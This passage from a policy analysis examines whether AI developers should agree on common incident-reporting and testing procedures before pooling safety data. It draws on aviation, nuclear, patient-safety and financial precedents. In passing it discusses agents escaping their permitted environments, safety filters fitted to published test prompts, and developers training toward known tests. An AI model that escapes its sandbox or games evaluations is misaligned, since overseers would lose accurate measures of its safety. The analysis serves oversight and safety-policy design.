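C does better outside the pool, so it leaves. A and B then have only one partner each. If they keep the rule at 6, A gains 10 but loses 16, so it leaves too, and B has nobody to share with. A and B can avoid this by moving to a rule of 3. Each then loses 1 and ends up 9 ahead, but they no longer get C's reports on near misses.

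No other single rule would have kept all three in the pool. A gain of 20 offsets a difference of at most about 4.5, so A would reject any rule above about 6.5 and C any rule below about 7.5. A and B could pay C to stay, but at a rule of 6 they would have to give up at least 16 of their combined 20, and they can make 18 without C. For all three to join without payments, each partner would have to be worth at least 12.5 and the rule close to 7. If a partner were worth less than 2, even B would lose from a rule of 6, and all three would be better off with no pool.

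In the last row of the table, each developer instead keeps its own rule and translates its reports into a form the others can use. The translation is imperfect and loses a quarter of the pool's value, so each developer gains 15 instead of 20. Subtracting 3 for the work of translating leaves a net gain of 12. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists such converters as one of four ways to make products work together. The others are letting each firm choose for itself, negotiating in a standards body, and following a leader.

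Translation does better here largely because each developer's loss is the square of the difference between the common rule and its own preference. If the loss were just the difference, the developers would lose 4, 2 and 6 under the rule of 6 and net 16, 18 and 14. All three would then prefer the common rule to translation. They would also prefer it with squared losses if their preferences were similar. With preferences of 4, 5 and 6, a rule of 5 leaves them with 19, 20 and 19.

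If translation destroyed half of the pool's value, each developer would net only 7, and A and B would do better by themselves with a rule of 3. A loss that large may be realistic for some parts of a procedure, since OpenAI's highest cyber threshold had no counterpart at two of its competitors. If each partner were worth more than about 31, the common rule of 6 would produce a higher total than translation, although C would still prefer to translate.

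Economists have reached similar conclusions about technical standards. *Forking, Fragmentation and Splintering* (2017) argues that separate standards can be useful when users have different tastes, but are wasteful when users want much the same thing, gain a lot from compatibility, and can't easily add converters later. Developers seem to differ more over which incidents to report than over how to write a model's version number, so the case for a common rule is probably stronger for version numbers.

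A real procedure has many parts, and voting on each part separately can also produce a package that nobody wanted. Suppose the developers vote on whether to report near misses, whether to set a 72-hour deadline, and whether to publish company names. A wants near misses and the deadline, B wants near misses and names, and C wants the deadline and names. Each proposal passes by two votes to one, although no developer wanted all three. *The paradox of multiple elections* describes a California ballot in which no voter was on the winning side of every proposition.

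Such a result may be harmless, since each developer in the example got its way on two of the three questions. It does more damage when the answers depend on each other. A might be willing to report near misses only if its name stayed secret. If it voted for reporting and then lost the vote on secrecy, it would oppose the reporting it had voted for. The developers could reduce this risk by voting on complete sets of answers.

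### When every member has a veto

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1988) studied what happens to compromises like these over time. *The Joint-Decision Trap* compares the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, with joint programmes run by West Germany's federal and state governments. In both, the member governments took part directly in central decisions, and all of them had to consent to important changes.

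Unanimity works fairly well for the first agreement. A government that expects to lose from it can stay out or demand compensation, so any agreement the members adopt should leave each of them better off than having none. But unanimity also gives the least willing member considerable bargaining power, because the others must win its consent by weakening the proposal or offering compensation.

Once the arrangement is running and leaving is difficult, a failure to agree instead leaves the old common policy in place, even if circumstances have changed and most members now think it is a bad one. A single government that still benefits can block reform, and each government treats what it already receives as the least it will accept. Scharpf calls this a trap because members keep the arrangement but cannot improve it.

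The same can happen to a reporting rule. Suppose the three developers first prefer breadths of 3, 4 and 5 and adopt a rule of 4, which suits them all reasonably well. Two years later, their agents do far more unsupervised work. B now prefers 10 and C prefers 12, but A still prefers 3. Under the rule of 4, B loses 36 and C loses 64, while A loses only 1 and vetoes any increase. If each still gains 20 from the pool, B and C would rather leave than accept the rule.

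Developers could leave a voluntary pool, or threaten to. Scharpf notes that Charles de Gaulle and Margaret Thatcher both won significant changes in European policy with such threats. The trap would be more dangerous if a law required developers to join the pool, or if regulators accepted only the pool's reports. A developer in B's position would then have to follow the old rule and run a second system for the events it thought important.

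Unanimity is less damaging when members approach a decision as a common problem. Scharpf distinguishes bargaining, in which each member asks what it will get, from problem solving, in which members look for the best way to reach a shared goal and settle separately who pays. He thinks a sense of common vulnerability helps members solve problems together, and the break-ins by AI agents may have given developers some of that. But he also found that problem solving easily slips back into bargaining when members distrust each other, which competing companies have good reason to do.

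Later research also suggests that common rules do not always sink to the level of the least willing member. Scharpf (2001), in *What have we learned*, notes a growing number of case studies in which some European regulations gave more protection than that level. Similarly, when New York adopted California's definitions, it lowered its threshold for a catastrophe, which broadened that part of its law.

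Developers could also avoid the trap by agreeing only a common minimum. If those in the first example agreed that everyone must report at least two kinds of event, A could stop there while B and C reported more, and nobody would have to weaken its own procedure. If C wanted a breadth of 12 mainly to examine its own failures, it would get everything it needs. But if it wanted to learn from A's near misses, a minimum of 2 would give it almost nothing new, and it would have to persuade A to raise the minimum.

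### Staying with an old standard

Even without a veto, developers may stay with a poor procedure because none wants to be the first to leave it. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, asked whether the benefits of a shared standard can keep an industry from moving to a better one. In their model, this can happen when information is incomplete, but not when firms have identical preferences and complete information.

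Suppose two developers share an old test, and each gains 5 from comparing results. A new test is worth 3 more to each. If both switch, each is 3 better off. If one switches alone, it gains 3 from the better test but loses the 5 from comparison, so it is 2 worse off. If one developer knows that the other has the same preferences, it can safely switch first, because the other would rather follow than be left alone with the old test.

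Now suppose the first developer cannot tell how much the other has invested in the old test. If p is the probability that the other will follow, the expected result of switching is

3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2

This is positive only if p is above 40%. Two developers that both want to switch may therefore wait indefinitely because each thinks the other probably won't switch. A third party could help by asking both in confidence. But if one of them has built its whole test programme around the old standard, asking will only confirm that it intends to keep that standard.

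A revision date, on which everyone moves to the next version, removes the risk of switching alone. It is the most practical answer to the fear of lock-in, but somebody still has to approve the new version. If approval must be unanimous, a single member can keep the old procedure in place by refusing.

An expiry date is stronger because the old procedure lapses unless the members renew it. A member that depends on the pool can no longer protect the old rule just by refusing to negotiate. But a member that would rather have no rule can now get its way by blocking renewal. As a compromise, the members could let only the disputed part expire and keep the agreed way of recording results, so that a disagreement over one test would not close the whole pool.

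Revising a procedure also makes new results hard to compare with old ones. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) updated a 2024 benchmark that tests whether models refuse harmful requests, and ran 14 models on both versions with the same language model as the grader. Scores range from 0, for a model that always complied fully, to 1, for one that always refused. On average, the models scored 0.06 lower on the new version, but DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.20 lower, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 on both. If a database replaced the old scores with the new ones, DeepSeek V3.2 would seem to have become less safe, though only the questions had changed. Running both versions for a time, as the benchmark's developers did, prevents this mistake.

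### When everyone misses the same thing

A common procedure may suit all of its users for years and then fail them all at once. In *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation* (2019), Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues that this happened to banks before the financial crisis of 2008. Under the Basel Accords, an international agreement on bank regulation, banks had to hold capital in proportion to the official riskiness of their assets.

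| What the bank did with $1,000 | Capital it had to hold |
|---|---|
| Lent it to a business | $80 |
| Lent it to a home buyer | $40 |
| Bought mortgage-backed securities with a good credit rating | $16 |
| Bought US government debt | $0 |

A bank with $40 of capital could therefore make $1,000 of home loans or hold $2,500 of securities backed by such loans. The low capital requirement for mortgages was plausible in the 1980s, when borrowers generally had good credit. By the mid-2000s, many of the securities contained loans to people who could repay only if house prices kept rising. The securities kept their high credit ratings and the capital rules treated them as safe, so banks in many countries bought them. When house prices fell, the banks got into trouble together, and because they managed risk in similar ways, they sold at the same time.

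Romano's main evidence is that banks held more of these securities, and in a more concentrated form, than insurers, pension funds and other investors outside the Basel rules. This supports the argument but doesn't settle it, because some banks also created the securities and held them while looking for buyers. Romano also accepts that banks may copy each other without encouragement from regulators.

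The case also weakens the reply that a common minimum leaves participants free to be stricter. American regulators could have required more capital for risky mortgages, and they already applied an extra limit on banks' total borrowing. They did not raise the requirement for mortgages, partly because politicians of both parties wanted more people to own homes. An AI developer would also be free to exceed a common minimum, but under commercial pressure it might treat the minimum as enough.

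Romano does not object to every common rule. A simple borrowing limit that treated all assets alike would not have steered banks towards mortgages. By the same reasoning, a common format for recording tests should carry less risk than a common pass mark. Developers using the same format can still look for different dangers, but a common pass mark gives them all a reason to work on the same ones.

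Shared algorithms can cause a similar problem. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organisation that uses it, yet leave society worse off because the organisations all make the same mistakes.

As an idealised example of the effect on safety testing, suppose three developers use the same software, it has a flaw that lets agents escape, and any one test has a 20% chance of missing the flaw.

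| | One common test | Three independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| All three developers miss the flaw | 20% | 0.8% |
| At least one developer misses it | 20% | about 49% |

If the developers don't share their findings, separate tests make it more likely that somebody will remain exposed. If they warn each other, the flaw stays hidden only when all three tests miss it, which happens in less than 1% of cases. Different procedures are therefore most valuable when developers pool what they find.

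Real tests are never fully independent, and their dependence is hard to measure. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, shows that the excess agreement researchers find among AI models depends on how much agreement they would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions they include. The same problem applies to safety tests. Suppose half of all flaws are easy and no test misses them, while the other half are hard and each test misses 40% of them. Each test then misses 20% of flaws overall. Even if two tests are designed separately, 8% of flaws (half of 0.4²) will get past both, twice the 4% predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates.

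Separate procedures also have blind spots. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Anthropic's Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) observe that much of the work on testing models for harmful intentions happens inside companies, which publish it late or never, so weaknesses can go unnoticed. They add that no single team can explore every useful test design. Their exchange of tests with OpenAI had a blind spot too, because Anthropic could not include OpenAI's o3-pro, which was incompatible with the interface that Anthropic's tools supported best.

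The exchange kept the variety of two separate test programmes, but its results were less precise. Anthropic's automated auditor started from about 250 instructions that Bowman and colleagues call fairly arbitrary, and they warn that the absolute scores mean little. This may be acceptable for finding unknown problems, but a regulator enforcing a legal threshold would need more comparable figures.

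A common procedure could also permit approved exceptions. Romano's *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* had earlier proposed this for banking. A country could depart from the Basel rules if other members reviewed its plan and monitored the results. They would withdraw permission if the departure increased risk to the whole financial system. An AI developer could replace part of the common test with its own method on similar terms. The reviewers would need to be independent enough not to reject a good method because a competitor had invented it.

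### Training towards a known test

The more that depends on a test, the more reason developers have to raise their scores without improving anything else. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes this as Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target for compliance, people optimise the measure instead of what it was meant to capture. This can happen without cheating. Engineers who know that a test covers 20 of 100 ways to misuse a model will naturally fix those 20 first. The model can then get a perfect score even though people can still misuse it in the other 80 ways.

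AI safety products provide some evidence of this. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that the safety filter with the best results on published test prompts, 91.0%, scored only 33.8% on newly written ones. The filter's developers may have fitted it too closely to the published prompts, or those prompts may have been in its training data. The new prompts may also have been harder, as may the revised benchmark on which DeepSeek's score fell. To separate these explanations, testers could write new questions of the same difficulty as the old ones and check that a model trained before either set existed scores equally well on both.

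A common test makes the problem worse in one respect, because every developer has the same target. But separate tests do not remove it, because a developer that writes, runs and reports its own test can fit its model to the questions more easily than anyone else, and outsiders would find this harder to notice. Without uniform rules, outside evaluators also work at a disadvantage to the companies they assess and face possible conflicts of interest, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

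The usual remedy is to publish the method and keep the questions secret. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends keeping evaluation material secure and maintaining it over time so that developers have less chance to game it. A shared body could split the cost of writing new questions among several developers. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to spot bad questions, so the body could publish each set after retiring it. Reviewers would then find mistakes late, but before the same mistakes were repeated in many later versions.

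New questions of the same type would not help developers find dangers that the test was never designed to detect. They would still need some open-ended testing, in which the testers decide what to look for and no score counts towards a target.

### What suits developers and what serves the public

The first example covered only the three developers' losses and gains, leaving out the people whom incidents might harm. Suppose a breadth of 10 would be best for the public, and the public's loss from each developer's rule is the square of that rule's distance from 10. Under the common rule of 6, the public loses 16 for each developer, or 48 in all. If the developers keep their own rules of 2, 4 and 12 and translate, the public's losses are 64, 36 and 4, or 104 in all. The arrangement with the highest total for the developers is therefore more than twice as bad for the public as the common rule.

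This calculation assumes that all three follow the common rule. If C can leave, A and B will adopt a rule of 3 and the public will do worse still, since those two rules alone give it a loss of 98. A government that wanted the benefits of the rule of 6 would have to make it compulsory or make the pool more valuable to C. The result also depends on the public's needs. If a breadth of 4 were best, perhaps because the authority could not read all the reports a broader rule would produce, the rule of 6 would still be better for the public than three separate rules, but a common rule of 4 would be even better.

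A rule can also suit the people who made it but serve the public badly. Scharpf's main European example is the Common Agricultural Policy, which guaranteed high prices for farm products. National agriculture ministers had a strong incentive to expand it because their own budgets did not pay for it. West Germany insisted on high prices to protect its farmers' incomes. Consumers paid more for food and also paid taxes to buy, store and dispose of the surplus. In banking, Romano found that the definition of core capital included weaker assets that were important to Japanese, American, French or German banks. People who fear that large developers would write AI rules for themselves are worried about this kind of result.

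Developers' complaints are still worth hearing, because developers know things about their systems that a regulator does not. People who fill in a form, whether engineers or hospital staff reporting a patient-safety event, may dislike it because it takes time or because it has no place for what went wrong. The second complaint points to a fault in the form. A regulator could ask any developer that objects to a rule for an example of a danger the rule would hide or useful work it would displace. A developer that can show only that the rule costs more than its old procedure may deserve help with the cost, but it has not shown that the rule is bad.

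## What happened when other industries harmonised before pooling safety data?

Aviation, nuclear power, medicine and finance have all tried to combine safety data from organisations that work differently. They standardised different parts of their procedures, and some began sharing data long before they had common categories.

| Scheme | What became common | What still varied | Which came first |
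|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation accident categories | Names and definitions of types of event | National databases and their own categories | Sharing |
| Nuclear common-cause failures | Definition of an event, and coding rules for each type of component | National reporting criteria | Agreement |
| US reactor indicators | Formulas and thresholds | Reactor designs, and so the risk behind a score | Agreement |
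| US patient safety database | Definitions and forms for national data | Forms for local use | Agreement |
| Financial incident format | Items of information in a report | Reporting triggers and deadlines | Separate national reporting |

### Aviation shared reports before it had common categories

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, collects accident and incident data from its member states. In 1999, ICAO and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), an American partnership of government and industry, set up a team to write common categories. According to a reference article, *CAST/ICAO Common Taxonomy Team (CICTT)*, the lack of standard terms had limited analysis and sharing, and existing schemes often had no place for hazards from new technology.

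Each category has a name, a code, a definition and notes on when to use it. IO-Aero's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* explains that one event can belong to several categories. If an engine fails and the pilots then lose control, coders can record both the cause and the consequence. The drawback is that the category totals can add up to more than the number of accidents.

Some notes apply to only one kind of aircraft. A note in the revision log of the joint team, CICTT, covers drones that stray from their path after losing their data link. If a faulty component cut the link, coders must use only the category for component failures. AI developers could similarly add a note about teams of agents without rewriting every category.

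Countries could keep their own schemes. Australia's accident investigator uses a three-level scheme that broadly follows ICAO's structure. It includes a category only if people report such events often or if the events are rare but important, because a fairly simple scheme produces better data (ATSB's *Occurrence category taxonomy and terminology*). A paper for a 2023 ICAO meeting describes how the Asia-Pacific region's airspace-monitoring data maps to the common categories. People can still misclassify events when they share definitions, and an ICAO group that includes about 17 states and eight large manufacturers reviews how accidents involving aeroplanes over 5,700 kg were classified.

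To learn about near misses, the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), needed people to admit mistakes that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. It handed its Aviation Safety Reporting System to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) consider this the best model for a voluntary system because NASA can guarantee anonymity and offer some protection from liability. Under the FAA's rules, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, unless the event involved a crime or an accident. People describe events in their own words, and NASA's analysts classify the reports afterwards. The system has run since 1976 and did not need the common categories to start.

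The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, technicians and air traffic controllers. The longer version of the paper, Wei and Heim (2025), cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Most of these reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. Bird strikes are usually not the pilot's fault, so the reporting rate may be lower for events that embarrass somebody.

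Overlapping systems can also help estimate how many events neither system recorded. Suppose developers send 60 AI incidents to a register and outsiders send 40, of which 30 are the same events. The developers reported 75% of the incidents that outsiders reported. If they also reported 75% of all incidents, the true total is about 80 (60 ÷ 0.75). The register contains 70 different incidents, so about ten are missing. This estimate will be too low if both groups tend to notice the same conspicuous incidents.

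Airlines also pool recordings from ordinary flights, through a programme the FAA started in 2007. Different aircraft need different limits. If a large jet should approach the runway at 150 knots and a small propeller plane at 105, an alarm set at 155 knots for both would miss the small plane approaching 30 knots too fast. An alarm set 20 knots above each aircraft's target speed would catch it. The SAFE exchange's rule on unauthorised access similarly depends on what each agent was permitted to do. But manufacturers work out an aircraft's target speeds, whereas the people who deploy an agent may never have written down what it is allowed to do.

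Aviation's protection for reporters would be harder to copy. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so NASA can make a report anonymous by removing the name and flight number, and the report is still useful. So few companies train the most advanced AI models that removing names would often fail to hide the source. People who report AI incidents would therefore need to rely more on legal protection than on anonymity. Analysts would also have less time to find patterns. An aircraft type may fly for decades, so a pattern found this year will still be useful in ten years, but a developer may replace an AI model before analysts have collected enough reports to see a pattern.

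### Nuclear engineers agreed first, then kept revising

Nuclear reactors have several back-up pumps and generators so that one can fail without causing danger. A common-cause failure disables several at once, for example because a maintenance crew made the same mistake on each. These failures are too rare for most countries to study from their own records. *General Insights from the International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Johanson, Rasmuson and colleagues, 2004) describes countries' different criteria for collecting and interpreting failure data as a serious obstacle to combining their records.

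Several countries started the International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) in 1994, and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency now runs it. Nine countries take part, with 202 reactors of four main types, about 48% of the world's total, according to Chatri, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*. For each type of component, the members draft coding guidelines, comment on them and collect trial data before they approve the guidelines and start exchanging data. This usually takes 18 months to two years, and publishing a report takes another two to four.

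The Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) General Coding Guidelines* (2012) define a reportable event as one in which a shared cause directly impairs two or more components over a relevant period. A component that still works but has begun to fail counts as impaired, so the exchange also collects near misses. Every record describes the cause, how the plant detected the problem, and how the plant responded. Pumps, batteries and other components each have additional guidelines.

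The members kept revising the guidelines after the exchange began. The revision log lists eight revisions between December 2004 and August 2010. One in 2007, when the project was 13 years old, added a definition of a complete common-cause failure, in which all the back-up components fail. The latest edition came out in April 2026, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*. The international part of the work costs only €155,000 a year, though each country also pays for its own data collection.

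A country that contributes complete data gets access to other members' data, whatever the size of its nuclear industry. If it submits all its experience with emergency diesel generators from 1990 to 2010, for example, it can see the other members' diesel data for those years. Each participant must also submit a formal statement that its data are complete. Similar terms could attract a small AI developer that has few incidents to report but wants to learn from larger developers.

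By March 2026 the database held 2,197 events, of which 173 were complete failures. It also recorded about 209,000 group-years of observation, where a group is a set of similar components doing the same job in one plant, so there was about one event every 95 group-years. Emergency diesel generators had 36 complete failures in 7,259 group-years, or about one every 200. A country with 20 groups of diesel generators would therefore see a complete failure about once a decade, too rarely to learn much about the causes.

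The combined data showed that human actions in design and operation caused more of the complete failures than manufacturing defects did. Chatri and colleagues, who work on the exchange, believe nobody could have established this without data from many sources. The exchange has also published an analysis of 59 events in which existing tests failed to reveal impaired equipment.

Common coding did not remove all the differences between countries. One country may require plants to report a minor impairment that another country ignores. To calculate failure rates, analysts must therefore check which plants and events are relevant, discard the rest, and allow for the remaining differences. Trial calculations for diesel generators and pumps confirmed that these steps were necessary, and produced estimates similar to other published figures.

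The nuclear timetable would be far too slow for AI models. A guideline that took two years to write could describe models that developers had already withdrawn. Methods for isolating tests and managing passwords and network permissions probably change more slowly, so detailed guidelines for them might last longer than guidelines for a model's behaviour. An exchange can be useful even with few AI developers, since the nuclear data exchange works with nine countries. But 10,000 copies of an AI model provide less independent evidence than 10,000 pumps, because every copy has the same weights and may fail in the same way.

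The nuclear exchange also has little data on new technology. Its records on digital control equipment contain ten events in 59 group-years. That is about 16 times the overall rate, but it is too little experience to establish a reliable rate, and the members intend to concentrate on what designers can learn from each failure. AI developers may have to do the same with early incidents.

### One score for reactors of different designs

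The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes safety indicators with common thresholds for its reactors. One of them is the rate of unplanned emergency shutdowns, adjusted for how long the reactor was running:

rate = shutdowns × 7,000 ÷ hours of operation

A plant with three shutdowns in 6,000 hours scores 3.5, while one with three in 8,400 hours scores 2.5. Canada's regulator uses a similar formula for automatic shutdowns (CNSC's *Reactor Trip Rate (RTR)*).

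NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains how the regulator chose the thresholds for its indicators. The NRC set the first threshold so that about 95% of plants fell in the best band. For the higher thresholds, where it could, it used risk models of a sample of plants to find the scores at which the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core would rise by 1 in 100,000 and by 1 in 10,000. The NRC acknowledges that the same score can mean very different changes in risk at different plants, because their equipment and operations differ.

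The NRC tested the indicators on 17 plants it had already rated. They generally separated the best plants from the worst but were less effective at distinguishing average ones. In another check, on accidental radioactive releases, only four of the 11 sites with poor records crossed the first threshold, and none of the six good sites did. Some plants had poor ratings because of design problems that no indicator measured, so the NRC also relies on inspections.

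A new reactor design can make an old indicator less useful. The NRC's results table has separate codes for "unique design" and "not applicable". *Comments on NRC White Paper Mitigating Systems Performance Indicators for New Reactor* reports that, for the AP1000, a newer reactor, the regulator found that none of a group of back-up functions affected risk enough to produce a sensitive indicator. Reporting an indicator consistently will not help if it hardly changes when equipment gets worse.

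AI developers have not agreed on an equivalent to 7,000 hours of operation. The table compares two hypothetical developers whose agents sometimes escape their permitted environment.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 2 million | 100,000 |
| Average length of a task | 3 minutes | 5 hours |
| Total running time | 100,000 hours | 500,000 hours |
| Escapes | 4 | 2 |
| Escapes per million tasks | 2 | 20 |
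| Escapes per 100,000 hours | 4 | 0.4 |

Developer A looks ten times safer than developer B per task, but ten times less safe per hour. Hourly rates would not stay comparable for long, because a faster model may do in one hour what an older model did in ten. Until developers agree on a measure, they could report tasks, running time and the number of actions separately. They would also need risk models linking an escape rate to the probability of serious harm before they could set thresholds as the NRC did.

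### The patient safety form that many organisations could not use

In medicine, a common form was agreed years before the national database opened, and it suited many of its intended users badly. A 2005 US law allowed hospitals to send confidential error reports to patient safety organisations, which analyse the reports and advise hospitals. The law also provided for a national database. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality developed standard definitions and forms, called the Common Formats, with advice from hospitals and patient safety organisations. Patient safety organisations may use other forms in their own work, but the database accepts only the Common Formats.

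The inspector general of the US health department (HHS) surveyed the organisations in 2018. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019) found that 31 of the 74 that replied could not contribute to the database because they neither accepted reports in the Common Formats nor translated other reports into them. Many found the formats unsuitable:

| Difficulty with the Common Formats | Organisations, out of 74 |
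|---|---|
| Not useful for certain events | 56 |
| Hard to translate other reports into them | 47 |
| No format for some of the data their members collect | 46 |
| Too little information | 40 |
| Too much information | 31 |

A longer form might have satisfied the 40 organisations that wanted more information, but it would have been worse for the 31 that already found the form too long. Some organisations may have had both complaints, since a form can ask many irrelevant questions and still omit an important one. For instance, one organisation found that the formats were designed for general hospitals and lacked details a rehabilitation hospital would want, such as whether a patient fell during physiotherapy.

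Users often chose the category "other" when nothing else fitted. One hospital used it for as many as half of its events, and one patient safety organisation found that up to 80% of the reports it received were marked "other". These reports were correctly formatted but contained too little of the right information for useful analysis.

The database also opened late. Officials had expected it to be ready for hospitals' data by February 2011, but its public website did not appear until June 2019, partly because removing identifying details had made the data less useful. By 2019 it had received 1.8 million records, 87% of them from three organisations. A National Academies review observed that lessons from the combined data had yet to emerge.

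Smaller pools were more successful. The inspector general estimated that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation and 97% of these found it valuable. Four in five said its analysis had helped to prevent further events. These ratings are hospitals' opinions, not measured reductions in harm, but there were practical benefits. One organisation's warning to its members about a faulty medical device helped a hospital find and fix the problem. Another organisation's membership quadrupled after it began holding confidential discussions, where staff could talk about errors they hesitated to report in writing.

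The poor fit of the forms was only part of the problem. HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) reports that 23 of 44 organisations that worked with hospitals used some version of the Common Formats in 2023, but only three of the 44 had sent data to the national database in 2022. About 20 therefore seem to have used a version of the form without sending data. Sending data cost money and brought little useful analysis in return. Hospitals also feared that, despite the law's protections, officials would use the reports to punish them.

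The formats also became less uniform as organisations changed them. Of five organisations that the inspector general interviewed for the 2025 report, four used modified versions and the fifth did not use the formats at all. The database received 200,110 reports in 2022, while one organisation alone collected about 500,000 a year.

Organisations that wanted reports of the same event did not always need the same facts. Medicare, the public health insurer, collected data on patients' falls to adjust its payments to hospitals. One patient safety organisation found this data of little use because it needed to know how to prevent the falls. AI regulators and engineers could also need different facts about the same incident.

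In 2019 the HHS Office of Inspector General recommended that the database accept other formats. The agency did not agree, but later tested ways to analyse written descriptions already in the database. The 2025 report suggests using AI to translate reports, or sending the same query to each organisation and combining only the answers. The second approach would let hospitals keep control of their data, but organisations would still need compatible definitions to add up the answers. The inspector general still lists its recommendations on alignment and new technology as unfinished, with updates due in March 2027.

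The comparison with AI is imperfect because the national database had to serve thousands of hospitals of many kinds. A few AI developers could discuss every disputed field directly, so they should find it easier to design a usable form. However, falls and medication errors are old problems, while new AI models can fail in ways nobody expected when the form was written. Developers could agree in advance to revise the form if people choose "other" more than, say, 20% of the time.

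Hospitals also have a way to check how much their reporting systems miss. The inspector general found that about a quarter of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered harm in 2018, and that hospitals' own systems had missed about half of those events. Hospital patients are a clear population for investigators to sample. AI developers could similarly sample the logs of agents' work, though they would first have to agree on what counts as one unit of work. The logs might also omit harm that happened later in someone else's system.

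### Financial regulators agreed on the contents of a report

Banks were already reporting incidents when regulators decided to make the reports more alike. Each authority had its own approach (FSI, *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)*, 2026), so a bank operating in several countries might have to describe the same failure in several ways. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, published a common format in April 2025.

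The FSB's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025) defines 87 items of information, 39 of which authorities may leave out. The items cover the affected services, the severity and cause of the incident, and the lessons learned. Authorities can ask for different items in the first, intermediate and final reports. They keep their own reporting triggers and deadlines, and adopting the format is voluntary.

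Regulators and companies developed the format together over 18 months. They estimated that more than 80% of the items would need little or moderate design work, and held several rounds of workshops on the others. They then tested the format on different kinds of incident. A public consultation drew 16 responses and broad support, according to the FSB's *Summary of document history* (2025). The format left reporting triggers and deadlines unchanged, which probably made agreement easier because no authority had to change what companies must report.

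This choice may still leave the resulting databases impossible to compare. Suppose 100 banks in each of two countries have an outage. One regulator requires a report of every outage, while the other requires a report only if more than 10,000 customers lose service, which happens at 20 of its banks. The first regulator receives 100 reports and the second receives 20, all in the same format, though the same number of banks had an outage in each country. The regulators can compare the causes of the large outages, but not the total number of reports.

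A bank can use the common format even if its regulator does not. With ten national forms, translating directly between every pair would require 45 crosswalks (10 × 9 ÷ 2), while translating each form into one common format and back would require ten. But the common format loses any detail it has no field for, so direct translation would be better when two national forms both contain such a detail.

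The United States also reviewed its overlapping rules for reporting cyberattacks. In 2023 a council led by the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements in force, administered by 22 agencies. It recommended a model definition of a reportable incident, a model deadline of 72 hours and a common form. These proposals went further than FIRE because they covered when a company must report as well as what the report should include. But they were only recommendations, so agencies still had to change their own rules to adopt them.

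It is too early to tell whether the data collected through FIRE help to prevent failures. The FSB plans a workshop in 2027 to hear about companies' and authorities' experience with it. So far, FIRE mainly shows that a large group of regulators and companies could agree on what a report should contain without agreeing on who must send one.

An AI incident would also fit awkwardly into FIRE's definition, which requires an adverse effect on "an entity" that then needs to respond and recover. A bank generally knows when its own payment system has stopped, but an AI developer's systems may work normally while its agent damages another company's computers. The definition would also exclude an escape that the developer stopped before it did any damage. AI developers could reuse many of FIRE's fields, but they would need to add details of the model, its permissions and the people affected outside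 the company.

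## Must procedures be agreed before they are pooled, and which parts of them?

Developers could agree on their procedures before pooling anything, pool what they already have and agree on procedures later, or pool one narrow kind of information while they negotiate the rest. Nuclear engineers took the first approach, and people in aviation took the second. People in AI have now tried all three.

### Agreeing first: the European Union's standards

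The EU's AI Act relies on harmonised standards, technical documents that explain how a company can meet the law's general requirements. If a company follows one, authorities presume it meets the matching requirement. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

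Adam Leon Smith attributes the delay to the complexity of the work, requirements that no existing international standard covered, and the need for consensus in one of the largest and most diverse committees in European standardisation. In October 2025 the two bodies decided to speed up the work by having a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus. In January 2026, CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reported that several standards were not expected until April 2027.

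The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026 and took legal effect on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). It covers quality management, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as governance, documentation and control over how a company develops and maintains its systems. Two companies could follow it and still test their systems very differently. The other standards were still in development in October.

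The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. It cites both the late standards and the late appointment of national authorities as reasons.

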